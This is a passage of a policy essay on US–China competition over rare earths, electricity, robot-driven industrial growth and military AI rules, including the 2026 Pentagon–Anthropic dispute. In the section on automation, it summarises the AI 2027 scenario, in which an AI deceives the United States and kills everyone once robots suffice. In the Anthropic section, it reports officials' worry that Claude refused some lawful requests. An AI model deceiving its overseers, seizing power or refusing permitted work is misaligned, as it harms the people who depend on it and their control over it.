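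Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile, is meant to cover temporary shortages. Hart and Funaiole caution that it comes late for gallium, which is already in short supply, so large government purchases could raise prices further. Stockpiling works better before a crisis, and for rare earths it need not be expensive. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of exposed magnet imports at a net operating cost of around $200 million.

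A Pentagon regulation also forces weapons manufacturers to change suppliers. From 1 January 2027, it bars them from using rare-earth magnets if any stage of production took place in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Major contractors lobbied for a delay because no Western supplier had grown large enough, according to Adamas Intelligence's *U.S. defense contractors seek second DFARS delay*. The same shortage threatens the Pentagon's plans for mass-produced drones.

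The Pentagon had begun investing in rare earths by 2020, five years before the April controls. The timing and size of the MP Materials deal strongly suggest that the controls accelerated an existing American policy.

The rivalry has so far had little effect on how much is mined. American mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, up from 45,500 tonnes, while Chinese output stayed at 270,000 tonnes and the world total rose by less than 3%. The bigger change in the first year of the dispute was in where the United States processed its ore. American exports of ores and compounds fell from 37,500 to 14,000 tonnes, and domestic output of refined compounds and metals roughly doubled to 8,900 tonnes. One year is a short period for judging the effect on mining, since new mines take about eight years to develop.

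The rivalry may even have discouraged some mining. Governments in advanced economies promised around $65 billion for critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023. But total investment in these minerals fell by 9%, which the IEA links to investors' caution about geopolitical tension and volatile prices.

### Permits for the deep sea

In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters. He cited China's growing influence over seabed minerals as a reason. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to collect nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In January 2026 the US agency responsible for the permits began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

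Most countries hold that only the International Seabed Authority can license mining there. The United States never ratified the treaty that created the authority. China said the American order violated international law, though it has its own interest in the area and holds more of the authority's exploration contracts than any other country.

The nodules contain mainly manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper, which are used in steel, batteries and wiring. They would do little to replace the magnet metals or gallium that China restricted in 2025. They would also need refining, and for several minerals, refining capacity outside China is scarcer than ore. Competition with China helped to justify the permits, but the project does not address the most urgent American shortages.

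### Cars and grids compared with AI and weapons

The Pentagon's purchases account for less than 0.1% of global demand for critical materials, according to *Critical Materials* (2024), a report from the GAO, Congress's audit office. Its share is higher for specialised rare-earth magnets. The trade publication Skillings estimates that the Pentagon needs 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes of them a year, about 1.2–1.6% of world output, and will need around 10,000 tonnes by 2030, which would be 4% of current output.

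Large numbers of small drones would do little to change this. A million small attack drones would need 1,000 tonnes of magnets, or 0.4% of world output, assuming a generous kilogram each. A surveillance drone needs about 38 kilograms, based on the IEA's figures, but no military buys millions of them.

Electric cars matter far more, as their motors account for 9% of demand for magnet metals, rising to 18% by 2030 under current policies. Total demand would grow by about a third between 2024 and 2030, and electric-car motors would cause almost half of the growth. Ordinary cars, wind turbines, appliances and industrial motors account for much of the rest.

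An AI data centre uses a lot of magnets but adds little to the world total. The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2025 could supply either 20 million electric cars or 6,700 AI data centres. One data centre therefore needs about as many magnets as 3,000 electric cars, and the world bought more than 17 million electric cars in 2024.

The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investment newsletter, relays the following IEA estimates for data centres:

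| Material | Data centres' demand in 2030, compared with total world demand in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Copper | 2% |
| Rare earths | 3% |
| Gallium | 11% |

Gallium is the exception because its market is so small. Data centres' share of copper demand is about half a million tonnes. The IEA expects world copper demand to rise by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, mainly because of electricity networks and new technologies. Existing and planned mines would fall about 25% short of demand in 2035. Electric cars and better grids would therefore require many new mines even without the rivalry.

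Robots are a larger source of demand in the agency's projections after 2030, and even more so if machines can do most of the work of building other machines.

### Coal plants, federal land and the electricity race

*AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (The Star, 2025) reports that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that the IEA projected their consumption would more than double by 2030. The effect is greater in the United States than in most countries because so many of the data centres are there. The IEA expected them to account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030.

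American officials often mention China when they argue for more power. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contrasted America's stagnant energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid. It called for faster permits, federal land for data centres and a stop to closing power plants early. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres, including the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. In January 2025 President Joe Biden had ordered agencies to offer federal land for the same purpose, so this policy has support in both parties.

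The link to coal is weaker. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, days before its planned closure. The department cited the risk of a regional power shortage, not China. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon connected plant closures with the AI race, but Trump had promised to support coal long before data centres became an argument for it. Keeping Campbell open had cost a net $80 million by the end of September, according to its owner, Consumers Energy.

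The administration's treatment of wind power is also evidence that the race is not the main motive. In August 2025 the administration halted work on Revolution Wind, a nearly finished wind farm off Rhode Island, until a court let construction resume. If its main concern had been electricity for AI, it would have had good reason to let the builders finish.

China is building far more of almost every kind of power plant than the United States. In 2024 it added about 277 gigawatts of solar power, while the United States added about 30 gigawatts in large solar plants. China also began building almost 95 gigawatts of coal power that year, the most in nearly a decade. In July 2025 it started work on a group of hydropower dams on the Yarlung Tsangpo river in Tibet. Their planned output is around 300 terawatt-hours a year, more than 70% of the electricity all the world's data centres used in 2024.

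Most of this electricity will go to factories, homes and vehicles. China approved more new coal plants after power shortages in 2021 and 2022. Those shortages are enough to explain the increase, so competition with the United States was probably not the main reason for the construction. The surplus still helps Chinese AI companies, and the construction affects American policy by giving officials a comparison to use in debates over permits.

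### Damage in Myanmar, Jiangxi and the Pacific

Much of the world's dysprosium and terbium comes from clay. To extract them, miners often pump a chemical solution into a hillside, collect the liquid that drains out and let the metals settle in open pools. If they manage this badly, acid and radioactive waste contaminate soil and rivers, and can keep leaking long after the mine has closed.

Myanmar produced over 40% of the world's mined dysprosium and terbium in 2024, according to the IEA, much of it in informal mines in the northern state of Kachin. The campaign group Global Witness used satellite images to count about 2,700 collection pools at almost 300 sites there by March 2022. Mining has also spread to Shan State. In April 2025 Thai officials tested the Kok River, which flows from Shan State into Thailand, and found 0.026 milligrams of arsenic per litre near the border, above Thailand's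 limit of 0.01. There are both gold mines and suspected rare-earth mines upstream, so the tests do not show which polluted the river.

China has similar damage from earlier mining. In 2012 its government estimated that cleaning up rare-earth mines around Ganzhou, in Jiangxi province, would cost 38 billion yuan. It later tightened control of domestic mines, while Chinese refineries bought more ore from Myanmar.

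Scientists led by the Natural History Museum in London studied a mining trial that The Metals Company ran in the Pacific in 2022. They found 37% fewer small seabed animals and 32% fewer species in the mining machine's tracks than before the trial. The company paid for the research, which makes the unfavourable result more credible. The scientists surveyed the site two months after the trial, too soon to learn much about recovery, though tracks from a test in 1979 are still visible.

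Some of these harms are more closely linked to the rivalry than others. Deep-sea mining has the closest link, since the American order names China. Demand for Kachin's rare earths comes mostly from civilian motors. Myanmar's output fell from 27,000 to 22,000 tonnes in 2025, the year of the rare-earth dispute, because conflict over control of the mining area had disrupted the border trade. China's export controls may even have weakened the incentive to mine there. They pushed European prices for dysprosium and terbium to around five times the Chinese level, but Myanmar's miners sell to China.

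### Has mutual dependence held the two governments back?

In 2025 each government learned how much the other could hurt it. The IEA estimates that China's October rules, if China enforced them fully and refused licences, would put at risk $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. In May and June the United States blocked sales to China of ethane, jet-engine parts and chip-design software, then lifted these limits after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Both sides retreated then and again in the Busan truce, each time after measures that hurt them, which is fairly good evidence that dependence restrained them.

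China also has a commercial reason not to overuse its strongest weapon, restricting rare earth exports. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to reduce its use of rare earths and now needs 30% less than it did then. Every new restriction makes a mine in Australia or a magnet factory in Texas more attractive to investors.

But both countries are trying to end the dependence. The United States is paying for refineries and magnets, and China is developing its own chips. If they succeed, each will have less to lose from the next confrontation. Ending the dependence will take years, at least for magnets. On current plans, existing plants outside China would meet less than 20% of magnet demand outside China in 2035, according to the IEA.

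The restraint is also narrow. It has protected carmakers and electronics companies, but China has kept its ban on supplying the American military throughout. Neither government is known to have delayed a weapon or an AI model to keep the minerals truce. A magnet shortage could still slow American drone production in 2027, but that would reduce the number of drones without any agreement to limit their use.

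## What if robots could build more robots?

Mines and factories need workers as well as ore and electricity, and no country can manufacture workers. Some forecasters ask what would happen if robots removed that limit. If machines could mine and refine ore, build factories and assemble more machines, output could grow as fast as the machines could copy themselves. Robotic forces, surveillance and extraction would then grow together, because the same industry could make drones, police robots and mining equipment. A state that chose not to build such an industry would soon be far weaker than a rival that did.

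This whole forecast depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. It requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and robots that such AI can operate reliably.

### An economy that makes its own workers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to solve robotics, after which economies could grow by tens of percent a year. "Rapidly multiplying robot factories" would let the leading country overwhelm others by sheer quantity: "Think millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". He concedes that many frictions could slow this. The series is also partly advocacy, since it urges the United States to win the race.

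In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) tried to calculate how fast an economy run by robots could grow. He used US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and machines each industry owns. Binder replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must also produce. He then worked out how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested their output.

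He estimates that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If an automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would still double every 20 months.

The incentive to invest would be strong. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works 24 hours a day and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks.

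These speeds are for an economy that has already replaced its workers. Binder also modelled the transition and found a slower start, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. His method assumes that twice the inputs yield twice the output, which is reasonable for a second car factory but less so for a second copper mine if the first mine took the best ore.

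### From 2 million robots to 8 million or 2 billion

China's factories had 2,027,000 industrial robots in 2024, China Daily (2025) reported, citing the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. In 2025 they installed another 354,000, or 59% of installations worldwide, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. American factories installed almost 38,500.

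Suppose China starts with 2 million robots. After ten years, it would have 8 million if the stock doubled every five years, about 28 million if it grew by 30% a year, and about 2 billion if it doubled every year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth of the world economy.

The table shows what these robots would need, assuming for illustration that each new one contains 300 kilograms of metal, including 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets (about as much as an electric car contains), and that every robot draws an average of 1 kilowatt.

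| Growth of the stock | Robots after ten years | Metal in the new robots (tonnes) | Magnets in the new robots (tonnes) | Electricity for all robots (terawatt-hours a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every five years | 8 million | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 70 |
| Grows by 30% a year | 28 million | 8 million | 77,000 | 240 |
| Doubles every year | 2 billion | 600 million | 6 million | 18,000 |

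The five-year path does not require AGI. The IFR expects China's industrial robot market to grow by 5–10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). If installations grew at that pace and no robots wore out, the stock would reach about 4 million by the end of 2029. The stock has recently grown faster than that, doubling in the three years to 2024, according to GMT8 Press' *China has the largest stock of industrial robots in the world* (2025). The robots added on this path would need less than a tenth of one year's world magnet output.

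The one-year path would need about 25 years' worth of today's magnet output, half of it in the tenth year. Engineers could design motors without rare earths, though they would be somewhat heavier or less efficient. The path would also need 60 times as much electricity as China's new dams on the Yarlung Tsangpo are planned to produce. Ordinary metal would be easier to find, since the tenth year's robots would need an amount equal to only about a sixth of the world's current annual steel output. These figures leave out the mines, power plants and factories behind the robots, which would need far more material. In Binder's calculation, robots and chips are only a small fraction of what an automated economy produces.

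The example also treats today's machines as if they could reproduce. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, and their number grows because companies buy them. China buys them partly for domestic reasons. The IFR points to an ageing population and labour shortages, though it says China's current five-year plan also stresses technological self-reliance.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

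If two countries both double their output every year and one starts two years earlier, it will have four times the other's output. That head start matters in a war, but the ratio stays at four to one as long as both countries keep doubling every year.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that itself speeds up, because more output pays for more robots and more research, which raise output further. Tom Davidson, who wrote it for the research group Forethought, illustrates this with the equation:

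Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.05. After five years they have 4 and 1.3. After nine years they have 20 and 1.8, so the larger country's lead has grown from twofold to elevenfold. In year ten the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

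Davidson calls his analysis speculative and raises several objections to it. One is that the rest of the world, which produces about 75% of output, could form a trading bloc and grow faster than the United States alone. A country would need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else. He thinks this is possible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

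Davidson finds copying a harder objection to answer. A country that is behind can take apart a robot instead of inventing one. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by selling their services abroad. An American AI might tell German workers how to build better robots, but those robots would then be in Germany. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Existing controls on chip exports are a small version of this.

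The country with the best AI might not build the most robots. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still dominate industry. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, so this is at least plausible.

### Rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers

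Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives people some power over them. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Binder argues that full automation would remove much of this power and "could make every state a petrostate." Rulers of petrostates can already ignore their people because they live off oil.

Aschenbrenner worries more about force. Robotic soldiers and police could be "wholly controlled by a single political leader, and programmed to be perfectly obedient", which would end the risk of coups and uprisings. Other AI systems could assess every citizen for disloyalty. Surveillance would become more powerful because it would require fewer people to cooperate. The police platform in Xinjiang still relies on human officers to investigate its alerts. Robot police could act on far more alerts and would be unable to refuse orders.

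Aschenbrenner applies this mainly to dictators, above all to China's leaders, and expects democracies to use a lead more responsibly. Binder's argument applies to any state. Davidson also considers whether a small group could seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

The oil comparison is less discouraging than Binder suggests, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. While courts and legislatures still have human soldiers to enforce their decisions, they could decide whose orders military robots obey. Countries without independent courts would not have this protection.

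*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group of forecasters, also describes an AI that stops needing people. In its "race" ending, the AI uses the competition with China to persuade Americans to deploy it ever more widely. The United States rapidly builds robots to help the AI work more efficiently, without realising that the AI is deceiving it. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues to industrialise. In the other ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside oversight. The forecasters aim for "predictive accuracy" but say they depict only one of many possible futures. The scenario explains why a robot industry would matter to a hostile AI, which could not keep its power plants running without one, but it is not evidence that such an AI is likely.

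### Factories, gearboxes and mines

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, examines the practical limits on robot production. It considers a scenario in which robots suddenly become useful enough to create almost unlimited demand at the end of 2027, while people still run the factories. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, though American companies could convert car plants in under a year.

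Gearboxes would be the tightest bottleneck. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Even if all current reducer production went into humanoids, it would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate clearly or probably achievable by the end of 2030 | Very hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
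| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | Over 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 1 billion |

These estimates imply that Aschenbrenner's billions of drones could not be built this decade, even if demand surged. But Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

One of their historical cases was faster than yearly doubling. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, partly because the country converted car factories to war production. A whole economy cannot double that way, because there are no factories outside it to convert.

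Binder doubts that raw materials would stop the growth. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow the economy only a little. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

The time it takes to open a mine matters more here than the cost of mining. A new mine currently takes about eight years to start producing, and an economy that doubled every year would grow 256-fold in that time. Robots could shorten construction, and governments could issue permits faster, but engineers would still have to find and test the ore. Yearly doubling could continue only if mines opened many times faster than they do now.

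### What humanoids and driverless mines can do now

Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière consider this a poor guide to the future because the numbers are still small. Most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Annual production of robotic arms, which do useful work, takes about eight years to double. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* reports that the IFR's trends include pressure to show that humanoids are efficient in real workplaces.

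Song Bin, an executive at the Chinese robot maker Rokae, said that average time between failures gets less attention than somersaults and dancing but is closer to what factories need, according to 央广网's *新安装量达35.4万台，中国保持全球最大工业机器人市场的地位* (2026). He said Rokae's arms had passed certification for 80,000 hours, about nine years of continuous work. A factory with 1,000 such arms would still have a breakdown every three or four days on average. If humanoids failed every 500 hours, 1,000 of them would have two breakdowns an hour. A self-expanding industry would need robots that could repair each other faster than they broke down.

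Repair also involves tacit knowledge, the skill that technicians gain from experience and rarely write down. Such knowledge is one of the issues in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate about whether AI could keep itself going if every person died. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks such AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never exist.

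Mines already use more automation than most construction sites. Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks at its iron-ore mines in Western Australia for more than a decade and supervises them from Perth, over a thousand kilometres away. In May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng began using 100 driverless electric trucks at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Hauling suits automation because the trucks repeat known routes on private roads. People still maintain the trucks, plan the blasting and deal with unexpected problems.

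Binder answers that a few remaining human tasks would not limit production much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But this works only if a former truck driver can learn to repair gearboxes or find ore, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be among the hardest to learn.

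### Who could refuse?

Voters might reject an economy that no longer needs their labour, and towns might refuse the mines and power plants. Binder expects regulation to slow the growth but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build next door. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even a ban by both countries would fail unless every other country also gave them up.

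Binder's reasoning depends on each government caring more about its rival's output than about its own hold on power. China's leaders have long worried about social stability, and mass unemployment would threaten it before robots could replace the police. Aschenbrenner accepts that they might decide AI endangers the party and severely restrict it, but he would not count on this.

People would also keep some bargaining power early on. Binder thinks the first boom might draw more people into factories because companies would need them to build the first robots. Workers could still strike, and governments would still need their taxes.

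## Has the race argument loosened the rules?

Binder claims that no country will be able to give up robots while its rival builds them. American officials and companies already use similar reasoning to oppose rules on today's AI, arguing that if the United States holds back, China will do it first. Because people can also use this argument to serve profit or ideology, it helps to check whether a rule changed and whether the people who changed it otherwise acted as if winning a race were their main concern.

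### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on robotic weapons is Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the American definition of an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a certain valley during the next hour may meet the standard by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target, even though nobody confirms each tank.

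The directive requires tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool the weapon. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from the operator.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before units receive them. Each time, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the official in charge of research or purchasing must all agree. Weapons that only defend a ship or base under an operator's supervision are exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

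The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision of the directive in 2025 or 2026, and a 2023 law requires it to tell Congress within 30 days of any change. The race has therefore not loosened this rule on paper. But the directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so the defense secretary could rewrite it. It also depends on having enough people to run and check the tests.

### The 2026 AI strategy and the testing office

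On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) begins with an executive order that makes American AI "dominance" national policy. It was one of three memos issued that day. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the memos as setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed.

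The strategy explicitly uses the race as a reason to loosen rules. It describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. The board could in principle waive parts of Directive 3000.09, though no such waiver appears to be publicly known.

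Rivalry with China is a plausible motive for the board, since slow certification delays useful software as well as dangerous software. But one part of the strategy is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which seems aimed more at American opponents than at China.

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 to 46. Congress created the office in 1983 so that people who neither build nor buy a weapon would judge whether it works. The armed services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders now check them. Hegseth said the office duplicated other work and slowed weapons deliveries, and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. The administration was also shrinking many federal offices with no connection to China, so cost-cutting and distrust of bureaucracy explain this decision better than rivalry with China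 does.

In October 2026 Hegseth asked which rules he could set aside on his own authority. He could set aside a directive, but not a test that Congress requires by law. The request shows what he wants, but it did not change the rules. That autumn he presented the push for military robots mainly as a lesson from Ukraine, so China was not the only reason for his hurry.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

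The January strategy also required officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not accept the clause without two exceptions. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August.

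American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After an 18-month review, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

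In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. "All lawful uses" might include having Claude search through the records that agencies already buy from data brokers. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

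The Pentagon argued that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander might not have time to call in a crisis. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary from PJ Media, reports that Claude had also refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Officials therefore worried that it might not perform a lawful task when they needed it.

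Both positions have some merit. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the military fights. But a company can usually decide what to sell, and the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an undisputed account in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which treated Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might treat Claude as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to force Anthropic to provide it without restrictions.

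Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on them. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

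On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and said the ban also applied to contractors. It later asked contractors to certify that they did not use the products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and set 30 September as the deadline for ending all activities involving the company. But contractors don't have to certify or remove anything unless a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

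Rival companies were willing to take the work. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. On the day of the ban, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" to his staff. Google and xAI also provide models for the Pentagon's AI platform. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

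### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One went to Lin's court in San Francisco and the other to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate it |
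| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Blocks the broader ban | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. She noted that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test every new version before use. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

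The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic could not tamper with an installed model, but they thought it could still build unwanted limits into Claude during training. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as writing that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that they also relied on Claude's past refusals, even though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. PJ Media reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" further than Congress intended.

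Under this reading of the law, almost any AI company could count as a supply chain risk, because they all shape their models' behaviour in training. This gives companies a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms even if officials never threaten them.

In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive, and Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

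In September the Pentagon said it no longer used Anthropic's products. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. Lin's order describes the limits much more narrowly.

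### Was China the reason?

Rivalry with China may help explain why the Pentagon wanted unrestricted AI, since the "any lawful use" clause comes from the same strategy that describes military AI as a race. It does not explain Anthropic's punishment well, because neither Trump's nor Hegseth's announcement mentioned China. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

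The government also gave up a model that Hegseth had just praised and that the military was using in the war with Iran, which would not help it win a race with China. In April, the appeals court cited the "active military conflict" when it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Pentagon's need for dependable software in that war is a more immediate explanation than China, although that need would justify changing suppliers but not banning contractors' unrelated business.

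Some of Anthropic's supporters also use the race argument. In October Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials told the court that the company's position strengthens America's global lead in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). Since the argument can support either side, it is unlikely to have decided the dispute. Ideology and a struggle over control are the explanations that best fit the punishment.

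Competition between American companies also mattered. If every leading laboratory had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or compel a company by law. Because others were willing to sell, it could drop Anthropic. The affair removed company-imposed limits that the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself, but it did not legalise mass surveillance or change Directive 3000.09.

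### "Mutually assured deregulation"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the race argument in civilian policy. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. The title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first. If each country drops its safeguards to get ahead, both end up exposed to the same dangerous technology.

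Abiri does not dispute that there is a race. He asks whether deregulation would help a country win it, which he thinks would require three assumptions to hold:

- **The lead must last.** Abiri cites a gap in performance between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
- **Rules must slow innovation considerably.** He argues that clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty for companies and investors.
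- **The extra speed must make the country safer.** He thinks deregulation would instead make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually leave nobody in control of AGI.

The first point is the strongest, but it is not decisive. Paul Scharre estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to twelve months behind. If he is right, two extra months of testing would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead. A government that expects China to catch up anyway can easily accept that loss, but one that expects the first superintelligence to dominate the world may not.

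The second point is weaker. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns pollution. One review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This suggests that well-designed rules may do little harm to competitiveness, but not that they usually speed up innovation. Pollution rules also don't show how much it would cost to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

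Abiri believes the race argument persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. If so, rivalry is often an excuse for deregulation that companies and politicians wanted anyway. OpenAI, for example, had commercial reasons to oppose strict rules before it made China part of its argument. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if AI rules there were too strict, though he soon withdrew the threat. In March 2025, when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

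### Who promotes the race story?

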